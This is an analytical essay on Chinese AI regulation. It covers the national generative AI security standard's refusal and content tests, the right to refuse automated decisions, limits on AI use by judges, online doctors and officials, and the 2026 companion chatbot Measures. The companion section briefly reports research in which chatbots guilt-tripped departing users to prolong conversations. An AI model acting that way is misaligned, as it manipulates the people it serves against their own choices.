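The national standard on generative AI security, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Although it is a recommended standard, Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation of the standard.

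Its tests refer to a list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subversion and separatism to pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

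| What the company tests | Minimum size of the collection | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | None set | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% by hand; 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 by hand; 1,000 by software | 90% in each test |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 by hand | At least 95% refused |
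| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 by hand | At most 5% refused |

Before it collects training data from a source, the company samples that source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters everything that remains, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or manual checks. The pass marks in the table apply to the filtered data.

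The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each form of discrimination. No minimum applies to keywords about defamation or privacy. The question bank for testing answers needs at least 50 questions on each core-values and discrimination risk but only 20 on each of the others, and the company must update it at least once a month.

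The two refusal tests check for opposite failures, so a model that refused every question would pass the first and fail the second. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", and subjects such as gender and health, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid China altogether. In a sample of 300, the model may answer no more than 15 of the questions it should refuse and refuse no more than 15 of those it should answer.

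The standard allows no failures in the sample for personal information. Testers draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and any item containing personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. But if 4,000 random items contain no violation, the true share of violations could still be as high as 3/4,000 at 95% confidence. That is about one in 1,300, or 750,000 items in a collection of a billion.

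The standard sets no pass mark for general factual accuracy. Testers only have to confirm that the company has technical measures to improve it. An answer that invents a criminal record for someone could fail the test for defamation, but only if the question bank includes a question that prompts it and the reviewer recognises it as false.

### What 90% on 1,000 answers shows

Suppose the model company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank, and its reviewers find that 900 of the answers contain none of the 31 risks. The model scores exactly 90% and passes.

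The score is an estimate, because another 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the bank holds only the minimum of 2,000 questions, the margin for the bank itself falls to about 1.3 points, because the reviewers have already seen half of it. But the regulator presumably cares about similar questions outside the bank, and the wider margin is a better guide to those if the bank represents them fairly.

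The standard makes no allowance for this margin. A model with a true rate of 80% would almost never pass, so the test does exclude models that are much too weak, but it is less reliable near the threshold. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six by luck, and if the company ran the test three times with fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass would be about 42%. The standard does not limit the number of attempts. It also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting, but does not require the company to keep those questions out of the final test, so a high score may partly reflect training on the same questions. Testing by the authorities is a safeguard, particularly if they use questions the company has never seen.

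A single overall score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions and 20 of them, the minimum, concern defamation. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of those. The model could defame someone in all ten answers, fail another 90 questions, and still meet the 90% pass mark. The score on those ten questions would be far more informative for the neighbour than the overall score, but the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk.

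The standard defines a risk test bank as a collection of questions that can cause the model to produce risky output, whereas most people ask a chatbot about recipes, homework or travel. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that one in ten of the chatbot's everyday answers is illegal or harmful. It also applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so keyword filters may stop some of the bad answers before a user sees them.

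How often the model fails in ordinary use depends on what people ask. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no filter answers a million questions a day, failing on 10% of risky questions and never on others. If one question in 1,000 is risky, it will give 100 bad answers a day. If one in 20 is risky, it will give 5,000. Its test score would be the same in both cases. The real figure could be worse than either, because users invent new tricks, hold long conversations and ask about events that happened after the company wrote its test questions. To measure how often the model fails in use, the company would have to sample real conversations. The standard requires regular monitoring and evaluation after launch but does not require companies to measure this failure rate.

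### Where people review content

The earlier Deep Synthesis Provisions required providers of synthetic media to review what users enter and what the system produces. Article 10 allows them to do so by "technical or manual" means, so a company can comply by using software alone, as long as the software reviews the content adequately. The provider is accountable for the review, but the article does not guarantee human oversight.

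Requiring a person to read everything would be impractical for a large service. At 30 seconds an answer, reading a million answers a day would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The national standard instead requires human involvement at particular stages, most of them before launch. Annotators must pass an assessment before they start work, and nobody may review their own labels. At least one other person must approve every label used to teach the model to be safe. Labels that teach ordinary tasks need only a manual check of each batch, but the company must discard the whole batch if the check finds illegal content. People then check samples of the training data and of the model's answers, as in the test above.

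Humans have a smaller role after launch. The company must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, but the standard's examples of their duties are following national policy and analysing complaints. The standard does not require them to read answers before users do. Assessors must interview the monitoring staff to see whether they understand their duties and can perform them, which is a better check than the one on the responsible person named in an algorithm filing. The standard also requires emergency measures for the model but does not specify who may order them or whether the monitoring staff can switch anything off.

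The standard also calls for a new internal assessment after every "important" update but does not define "important". A company that changes its model every few weeks therefore has a reason to treat most changes as minor. CSET doubts more generally whether the stricter requirements can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release new models.

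### Tracing output by its label

When review fails, a label can help establish where the content came from. Zou and Zhang trace the Chinese labeling requirement to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 16 requires providers to add marks that do not interfere with use, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. Article 18 forbids anyone from deleting, altering or hiding the marks. The Generative AI Measures apply the same rules to images, video and similar output. The cybersecurity standards committee published technical guidelines in August 2023. The CAC proposed more detailed rules in September 2024, and the final version took effect on 1 September 2025.

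Those rules use two kinds of label. An explicit label is a notice to the viewer, such as the words "AI-generated" on an image. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, where software can read it, and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules also require online platforms to check for labels and add their own notices where necessary.

Suppose someone uses an image generator to fake a photograph of a neighbour's arrest and posts it online. If the metadata is intact, investigators can identify the provider and ask it to search its records for the image's reference number. Those records may lead to the user who generated it. The label therefore helps to assign responsibility even if no one was monitoring the system. Regulators enforce the labelling requirement, and penalised three platforms under it in April 2026.

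Tracing works best against people who make no effort to avoid it. A screenshot usually doesn't keep the original metadata, and someone who runs an open model on a home computer may never add a label, so a missing label is poor evidence that a photograph is genuine. The ban on removing labels gives the authorities another offence to charge, but they first have to find who removed the label. For the chatbot's false statement about a criminal record, the label would add little, because the user already knew which service it came from.

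## Decisions Chinese law reserves for people

A company can meet most of the duties described so far largely with software, but Chinese rules restrict automation for a few kinds of decision. People can refuse some automated decisions about themselves, AI may not decide a court case, and software may not write an online patient's prescription. Guidelines for government offices also limit AI to a supporting role. These rules come closest to requiring a "human in the loop", a person who has to act before the system's output takes effect. Such a requirement is easy to meet formally, because the person can approve whatever the system produces.

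### The right to refuse an automated decision

If the delivery platform's software suspends a rider's account after a run of late deliveries, the Algorithm Provisions give him no right to have a person reconsider the decision. He may have that right under Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair, and it forbids unreasonable differences in price and other terms. A company that targets people with automated marketing must give them an opt-out much like the one in the Algorithm Provisions. If an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

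The definition in Article 73, as the National People's Congress translates it, covers software that evaluates a person's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and then makes a decision. Software that suspends a rider because of his delivery record fits that description. It is harder to say whether a two-day suspension has a "significant impact", since the law sets no threshold.

The platform may let software decide by default, so the right also depends on the rider finding out that it did and objecting. The equivalent EU provision prohibits such decisions in principle, with exceptions, as Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*.

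If the rider objects, Article 24 doesn't specify who must decide. It doesn't require a reviewer to see the evidence, understand the software or have the power to lift the suspension. The platform could ask a clerk to confirm the suspension and argue that the decision is no longer automated "alone". A court might reject that argument, but the article's text doesn't rule it out.

Article 55 requires a company to assess the impact on individuals before it uses personal information for automated decisions, whether or not the impact is significant. Under Article 56, the assessment covers whether the purpose and method are legitimate and necessary, the effects and security risks, and whether the safeguards match those risks. The company must keep the report and a record of the processing for at least three years. The platform could list human review as a safeguard, but Article 56 does not mention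 it. The file might therefore show that the platform planned to have people review suspensions, but not what anyone did about this one.

The rider may never see the company's assessment, because the law leaves open whether companies must publish any part of it, as China Justice Observer notes. Companies must also audit their own compliance regularly, and a checklist from the law firm Han Kun (2026) includes the transparency of automated decisions among the points to examine.

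The penalties are far heavier than those for algorithm filing. In serious cases a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan, which is 500 times the maximum under the Algorithm Provisions, or up to 5% of the previous year's turnover. Individuals directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan and barred from senior posts. In civil suits, Article 69 reverses the burden of proving fault, so a company that has infringed someone's rights in personal information must pay damages unless it can prove it was not at fault. This helps a rider who cannot inspect the system, although he still has to show that the platform infringed his rights.

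### Explanations in court

Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) write in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* that Article 24 is aimed directly at algorithmic price discrimination, but they find that consumers very rarely win such cases. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), of a Shanghai district court, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the right to an explanation is too vague for courts to apply consistently. They propose that judges first decide whether the decision had a significant impact, then examine whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable, with the required detail depending on the setting.

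Disputes about profiling and automated decisions often reach court under other laws. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing Communist Party office, includes a case in which a user alleged algorithmic discrimination by a travel platform and sued it for abuse of market dominance. CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* describes a dispute over an education platform that required users to enter their occupation and English level for profiling. The outcome depended on whether their consent was valid. According to Lv's *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (2026), the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinions on AI disputes also address algorithmic price discrimination.

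A case that the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025 is closer to the rider's situation. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates the court's summary. A user named Tang had posted just over 200 characters of advice about part-time work and learning to drive. The platform decided the text was AI-generated and unlabelled, hid it and banned him from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform unsuccessfully, then sued for breach of contract.

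The court accepted that the platform could use an algorithm to look for unlabelled AI content. It also thought that users should normally offer some evidence that they wrote a text, such as a draft or source file. But Tang had written his answer on the spot and could not reasonably have had a draft. The platform controlled both the tool and the judgement about its result, so the court required it to explain the decision.

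The platform produced its algorithm filing, but the court could not confirm that the filing was relevant to the dispute. The platform also relied on human reviewers, who looked for "very obvious" human emotion in the text, a standard the court found unscientific and unconvincing. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

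The court therefore required more than the presence of a human reviewer. It asked what standard the reviewer had applied, which Article 24 does not specify. If other courts did the same, the clerk who confirmed the rider's suspension would need a better reason than the software's score.

The case is still a weak precedent. The Beijing Internet Court's Chinese summary bases the decision on the contract between Tang and the platform and does not cite Article 24. China IP Law Update says the court's published cases may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court also selects them. It lists two other cases from the same batch as selected, but not Tang's.

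### Judges who use AI

The rule for judges is much more definite. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from making judicial decisions in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and whoever makes the ruling is responsible for it. Users can decline the tool or stop using it at any time. The judge who is accountable for a decision can therefore reject the AI's output, a power that the responsible person in an algorithm filing may not have.

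The opinions require courts' AI systems to be open to examination and their results to be traceable. They do not require judges to record which AI tool they used, what it recommended or why they agreed, or to tell the parties that they used one. Lawyers can face a stricter rule. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court required them to fully disclose their use of AI in civil proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

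A judge's main reason not to copy an AI system's recommendation is that she will be held responsible for the decision. That reason is weaker when errors are less likely to be noticed. Without a record of the recommendation, an appeal court would struggle to tell whether she had considered the case herself.

A judge may also be short of time. Shenzhen courts introduced an AI-assisted trial system in 2023 that covers case filing, document review, hearings and drafting, as well as 85 other workflows. China Daily (2025) reports that it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. A judge could spend the time saved on the evidence or on the next case. The figure comes from a news report rather than a controlled study, and it does not show how often judges changed a draft or whether their rulings became more accurate.

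The Supreme People's Court's own opinions add another pressure by encouraging courts to build AI that warns of deviations from the usual standards of adjudication and looks for judicial irregularities. Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, describes pilot systems that suggest how to try a case and check whether judgments are consistent. Such checks may catch a careless or corrupt judge. But a judge's formal right to ignore the tool is weaker if doing so triggers a warning, because she may then have to explain herself to her superiors, whereas accepting the suggestion attracts no attention.

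Training could help people recognise a bad AI recommendation, but the Blavatnik School of Government describes training on AI in Chinese criminal justice as neither mandatory nor systematic. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, warned that judges should review case details personally instead of relying on AI summaries, and that she wants more detailed guidelines. Caixin Global's summary of her remarks is labelled as AI-generated and for reference only.

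### Doctors who treat patients online

Online medicine has the most concrete rules. In February 2022 the National Health Commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）*, trial rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment. Under Article 13, doctors must verify their identity before seeing a patient, and AI software may not impersonate or replace them. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and strictly forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

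Several other provisions make it harder for a doctor to sign whatever a machine produces:

- The doctor must keep the patient's earlier medical records and judge whether the case is suitable for online follow-up. If it turns out to be a first consultation, or the patient's condition has changed, the doctor must stop and refer the patient to a physical hospital.
- The clinic may not supply medicine before the doctor has issued the prescription, so it cannot dispense first and collect a signature later.
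- A doctor's income may not depend on drug sales.
- The clinic must keep medical records for at least 15 years, and chats, audio and video from the consultation for at least three.
- The whole process must be traceable, and the clinic must give the provincial supervision platform access to its data.

These records are more useful than a signature alone. If a doctor prescribed an antibiotic without asking about allergies, an inspector could find the omission by comparing the chat with the prescription. But the rules do not require the doctor to explain each decision, and an inspector still has to check the records. Article 25 encourages provinces to use AI to analyse and supervise online care, so software may help choose which doctors' work an official examines.

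China's national ban on automatic prescriptions was already three years old in February 2025, when health authorities in Hunan province again prohibited the use of AI "and other automated methods" to generate prescriptions, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). News reports presented this as a new ban. The repetition suggests that officials feared clinics would overlook the national rule as generative AI spread through health care, but it does not show how many had broken it.

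The wording also leaves room for doctors to rely heavily on AI. A doctor could read an AI-generated diagnosis, accept it without much thought and type the prescription herself. She would have issued it personally, as Article 21 requires, and an official would have to argue under Article 13 that the software had in effect replaced her. The rules apply only to online care by medical institutions, so they do not cover software in a hospital ward or a general chatbot that recommends a medicine.

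Article 34 makes an independently licensed online hospital legally responsible if something goes wrong. If the online service is only a second name for a physical hospital, the physical hospital is responsible. The patient therefore does not have to work out which software supplier was at fault before finding someone responsible. The hospital's partners in the service also bear responsibility under their agreements, and doctors remain subject to the ordinary laws on medical practice.

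### Officials and government AI

Government offices have weaker rules. Wang Xixin (2026), a law professor at Peking University, argues in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* that Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law also binds state bodies, because Article 33 applies the whole law to them unless it provides otherwise. In theory, someone whose benefits an agency cut by algorithm could refuse a purely automated decision, but Wang reports that no citizen in China has yet sued the government over such a decision. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025) calls the clause on the right to refuse crude and proposes a clearer definition of "significant impact" for administrative cases.

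The most specific text on government use of AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning agency. The guidelines tell departments to keep large models in a "supportive" role. Departments may use them to draft documents, suggest how to handle an enforcement case or give opinions on a project under review. The guidelines imply that an official makes the final decision, but they do not specify which official or list decisions that a model must never make.

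The guidelines also do not always require a person to check the output. Departments must have a content review process for services to the public and businesses, but manual review is only one option. Others include real-time risk controls and cross-checking by several models, so a department could comply by having one model check another. Departments must keep logs and audit them regularly. The logs could show what the model produced, but the guidelines do not require officials to record why they accepted it. Under the guidelines, departments should not force staff to use AI, which gives some support to officials who prefer to work without it.

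Some offices already use AI extensively. One enforcement bureau in the Beijing casebook is trying out AI at every stage of its market-regulation cases. How much its officials add to the AI's work is unknown, and Wang Xixin finds no systematic empirical research on automated administrative decisions in China.

The best-known scandal in this area involved too much human intervention. In 2022, to stop a protest over a banking fraud, local authorities in Henan turned the COVID-19 health codes of people planning to attend red, which restricted their movement. The codes were supposed to reflect health risk, but officials could override the system. After a public outcry, only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, and Wang Xixin concludes that the Personal Information Protection Law looked more or less powerless against the state. Under Article 68 of that law, a state body that neglects its duties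 faces an order to correct the fault and discipline for those directly responsible, but not the large fines that companies face.

A human decision-maker protects citizens only if someone else can check that person's decision too. This will matter more as government systems take on more of the work. The guidelines that prescribe a supportive role for AI also encourage departments to explore AI agents. A December 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a state research institute) and Peking University, *政务智能体发展研究报告*, describes government agents as systems that can decide independently, call tools and carry out tasks. It found that they were moving from trials to large-scale use.

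## Companion chatbots: the duty to intervene under the 2026 rules

The rules for judges and doctors reserve certain decisions for humans. The first draft of China's rules on companion chatbots similarly would have required a person to take over the conversation from the AI when a user spoke of suicide. The final text, the Companion Measures, drops that requirement but still requires the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

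The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025. It and four other bodies issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July.

### Why regulators acted

A companion chatbot plays a character, often a friend or lover, and can keep up the relationship for months. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes Chinese users who modelled virtual lovers on television characters or recreated dead relatives with customised voices. In an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan said dependence can develop as users confide in a chatbot that answers at any hour and mostly agrees with them. What they disclose then helps the system find their emotional weak points and keep them talking.

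China already limited the time minors could spend on video games. The draft was the first attempt to apply such anti-addiction measures to AI, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026). Participants in Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a character on the American platform Character.AI.

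Singer and Sheehan write that China had seen no comparably publicised incidents. However, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), by Dong and Wang, two legal scholars at Xiamen University, cites Chinese media reports that AI chat software, including an app called Zhumengdao, had induced a ten-year-old girl to harm herself. Shanghai's internet regulator summoned Zhumengdao in June 2025 over what Sixth Tone describes as vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors.

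In an official commentary summarised in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology notes that state policy calls for faster development of companion AI. Article 6 of the Measures encourages its use for keeping elderly people company and caring for children.

### Which chatbots the rules cover

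In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction" to the public in mainland China. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve such interaction.

The draft had no list of exclusions and did not require the emotional interaction to be sustained. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that nearly every public chatbot could have met the draft's definition. Han Kun treats continuity as the key to the final version's scope, so in its reading the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single conversation with a customer service bot.

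Many products fall between those two. Suppose a student uses a homework tutor for a month and then begins telling it every night how lonely she is. The education exclusion applies only if the service involves no sustained emotional interaction, so the tutor's status may depend on how people use it, and the provider may discover that only after launch.

A technical standard could settle some of these cases. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's cybersecurity standards. He would classify a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the result affects its output, and it uses a "structured empathetic style". An ordinary assistant that noticed a user was upset and softened its reply would meet the first two. Hong proposed this test for the draft rules. Under the final text,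 a regulator would also have to decide how long such exchanges must last to count as "sustained".

### A user who speaks of suicide

The Chinese text of the 2025 draft and the final Measures gives a companion chatbot's provider different duties when a user tells the chatbot she is about to kill herself.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strongest duty | User explicitly proposes suicide, self-harm or a similar extreme act | User is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens life or health, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss |
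| Response to the user | A human takes over the conversation | Provider takes "necessary measures" to intervene, such as offering help |
| Whom the provider contacts | Guardian or emergency contact | Guardian or emergency contact |
| Who must supply such a contact | Minors and elderly users | All users |
| What the security assessment covers | Emergency measures, including human takeover | Recognition of extreme situations, emergency response and management of interventions |

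The final text no longer includes the human takeover in either the article on emergencies or the list of things to assess. A provider may still have a trained employee join the conversation, which would count as a way of offering help. But it could instead display a crisis line's number and send an automatic message to the woman's sister, and no article clearly forbids this. Under the final text, the sister is the only person certain to be involved, and she does not work for the provider, may not have seen the conversation and has no control over the chatbot.

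The final rules widened the duty in other respects. Under the draft, a healthy 30-year-old did not have to register an emergency contact, so the provider might have had nobody to call. The final Article 12 requires providers to ask every user for the necessary information, including age and a guardian or emergency contact. The duty to contact someone now also applies when a user of any age is losing a large sum to a fraudster, whereas the draft covered only elderly users in that situation.

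The available texts do not explain why the CAC removed the takeover, but there were strong objections to it. Singer and Sheehan call it "logistically complicated". They also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed to be private could make the crisis worse.

Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users a day, and 100 of them say they intend to kill themselves. Its software detects 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Staff would have to take over roughly 10,100 conversations a day, of which fewer than one in 100 would involve a real emergency. At 20 minutes each, these would occupy about 420 people working eight-hour shifts. A small company could not afford that many staff, and a large one would struggle to find enough trained people.

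False alarms remain a problem even without the takeover, because the provider must still contact someone. If software alone decides, thousands of families could receive a frightening message about a relative who was quoting a song or writing a crime story. The Measures limit the duty to cases where the danger is clear, which should reduce false alarms. A careful provider would have an employee read the exchange before calling anyone, but Article 13 does not require this. It also makes no exception for users who are afraid of their emergency contact.

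### Staffing, detection and reminders

Article 9 makes the provider primarily responsible for security and requires much the same internal procedures as the Algorithm Provisions. Content-management technology and staff must suit the type and size of the service and its users, but the article sets no staff-to-user ratio and does not require night staff. Singer and Sheehan regard such staffing as common sense, but note that some AI companies failed to provide it as their user numbers grew exponentially.

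The provider must then detect when users are at risk. The draft told providers to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence. The final Article 13 asks them to identify the safety risks that users face while protecting their privacy. These aims conflict because software can recognise despair in a private conversation only by analysing it. Xin thinks the proper limits of platform intervention still have to be worked out in practice.

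If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage her to seek help. If she is in clear danger, the provider must intervene and contact someone, as described above. If she shows signs of excessive dependence, a pop-up or similar notice must remind her that the replies come from an AI.

The rules also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone both describe it as applying to users who seem dependent, but Article 18 puts it in a separate sentence that applies to all users. The draft reminder would have told users to pause. The final version only has to tell them to watch the time, and they can dismiss it and keep talking. Two hours is stricter than California's three, but Singer and Sheehan's comparison of the two laws offers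 no evidence that either interval reduces dependence.

Article 19 probably has more practical effect. Providers must let users leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and must then stop the service promptly. They may not prolong the conversation to keep users there. Xin cites foreign research in which chatbots tried to prolong conversations by making departing users feel guilty. A provider would now be in breach if its chatbot replied to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay.

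Providers also need separate consent to train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. The draft had required it for all user conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften the draft rule because almost all the companies train on user conversations. Even the narrower rule could heavily affect companion services, since people tell them about their health and their families.

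### Minors and elderly users

The final rules for minors are stricter than the draft, which let providers offer emotional companionship to minors with a guardian's consent. Article 14 of the final text bans virtual partners, relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18, even with a parent's or guardian's consent. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other service the Measures cover.

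Providers must also offer a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders of reality. It lets parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of how their child uses the service, block particular characters and restrict spending. If a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the user to this mode or take other prescribed steps, and offer a way to appeal. Adults mistaken for minors can use this appeal, but the Measures do not guarantee that a person will review it.

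For elderly users, by contrast, the final text loosens one of the draft's restrictions. It drops a ban on chatbots that imitate the user's relatives, and requires services to give prominent risk warnings, offer guidance on healthy use and promptly answer requests for help. A chatbot may therefore imitate a widower's late wife if the service meets its other duties.

Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security risk in its service to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. The equivalent article in the draft concerned risks involving an individual user, and could have led a provider to cut off someone in a crisis. The final article also drops the draft's requirement to report to the authorities.

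### The security assessment and the penalties

The assessment does not depend on the public-opinion trigger. Article 22 requires a provider to assess its service and send the report to the provincial office of the CAC in any of these situations:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing product;
- new technology brings about a major change in the service;
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
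- there is a security risk that may affect national security or the public interest;
- the CAC or another responsible department specifies a further situation, or a provincial or higher office of the CAC demands an assessment.

Launching a service is enough to require an assessment, so even a start-up with 50 users has to carry one out. The thresholds matter mainly for services that have grown since their first assessment and those already running in July 2026.

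The report must cover the provider's safeguards, training data, number and ages of users, time spent on the service, protection of minors and elderly people, and handling of complaints. It must also describe how the provider recognises and responds to extreme situations and whether it has corrected major problems found earlier. But the Measures set no minimum standards for performance, such as the share of suicidal users the software must recognise or how quickly someone must call the emergency contact. A provider could therefore report that it has a detection system without showing that it works.

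Provincial offices conduct a desk review of the reports every year and verify the facts. They can order a new assessment if a provider has not done one properly, and they can inspect the provider's premises where necessary. Companion services must also complete the ordinary algorithm filing, which the authorities check annually. The Measures do not require official approval of the assessment before launch, but the separate large-model filing may still delay a new service.

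Article 25 also requires app stores to verify a companion app's assessment and filing, and to refuse, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This helps against a provider that never contacted the authorities, because a store can easily see that a document is missing. However, a store would struggle to judge whether an emergency procedure works.

If officials find a substantial risk, or an incident has occurred, they can summon the company's legal representative or main person in charge for an interview, and the company must then correct the fault. Either person may have more power to change the product than the employee named in an algorithm filing, so a summons is likely to get the fault fixed.

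The fines are low, and a halt to new registrations would cost a company with millions of users far more. Where no higher-ranking law applies, officials start with a warning and a deadline, as under the Algorithm Provisions, and can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. They can halt new registrations even at the warning stage, and when they impose this fine they also order the provider to stop the service. If the violation endangered someone's life or health and harm resulted, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, at most about US$30,000. The draft contained no fines of its own.

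According to Singer and Sheehan, California relies more than China on private lawsuits when companion chatbots contribute to self-harm, so companies can choose their own precautions and pay damages if those fail. The Chinese Measures prescribe the precautions and leave enforcement mainly to officials. They do not give the family of a user who dies a special right to sue.

### Why Doubao, Qwen and Tencent withdrew their companions

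Three of China's largest technology companies removed companion features from their general AI assistants shortly before or on the day the Measures took effect. Tencent removed its feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that customised agents would go offline on 15 July. On 4 July, Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable its "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created agents on 10 July, and its broader agent functions on 15 July.

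The word "agent" is misleading here. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that the companies removed chatbots with a fixed character, which people used for role-play, language practice or writing, rather than AI agents that shop or make bookings.

The Associated Press's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that one user, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Article 20 requires providers to give advance notice when they end a service, but sets no minimum period. Qwen's users had six days before the first shutdown and then lost access to their old conversations, while Doubao's had until 15 October to save their data.

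Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, writes that the new rule forced the three companies to act. The companies gave blander explanations, and ByteDance cited only "product function adjustments". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote industry observer Liu Dingding, who thought the companies might be trying to improve safety and compliance and to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

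The Measures very likely played a part, given the timing. Alibaba's phrase "humanlike interactive agents" also closely matches the Measures' name for the services they regulate. A company that keeps a companion feature in a general assistant has to assess the feature, look for minors among its users and watch for people in danger. Removing the feature is cheaper than meeting these duties if few users pay for it.

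But the Measures do not forbid companions for adults, and ByteDance did not leave the business. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. Users could move their data to that app, Maoxiang. Several other chatbot services said that users were arriving from Doubao and Qwen, and began to require identity checks. The rules therefore seem to have partly pushed companions out of general assistants and into specialised apps, where a provider can apply the duties to everyone who signs up.

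The companies also removed more than the Measures cover. Chen notes that users could create tutors and named assistants with the same tools, and these would normally be exempt. There were so many user-made characters that deleting them all may have been easier than working out which ones offered sustained emotional interaction. A vague definition can lead companies to remove exempt characters even if regulators intend to apply it narrowly.

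Other enforcement was also under way. Ma and Zhang report that Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the Measures took effect. Sixth Tone attributes the companies' earlier tightening mainly to suggestive content, which had already led the developer MiniMax to pull its companion app Glow from several stores in 2023. The July deadline was therefore probably set mainly to comply with the Measures, but the companies may have lost interest in the feature mainly for other reasons.

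### Unclear definitions and duty-bearers

Dong and Wang welcome the Measures but consider "emotional interaction" too abstract. If regulators read it broadly, they will spend their limited time on low-risk tools and have less for services that foster dependence. They would list typical companion products in Article 2 and ask whether building or maintaining an emotional relationship is a main function of the service. This test would help the homework tutor, whose main function is teaching, even if a lonely student confides in it. But a company could evade it by marketing a virtual girlfriend as a language coach, unless officials looked at how the product behaves.

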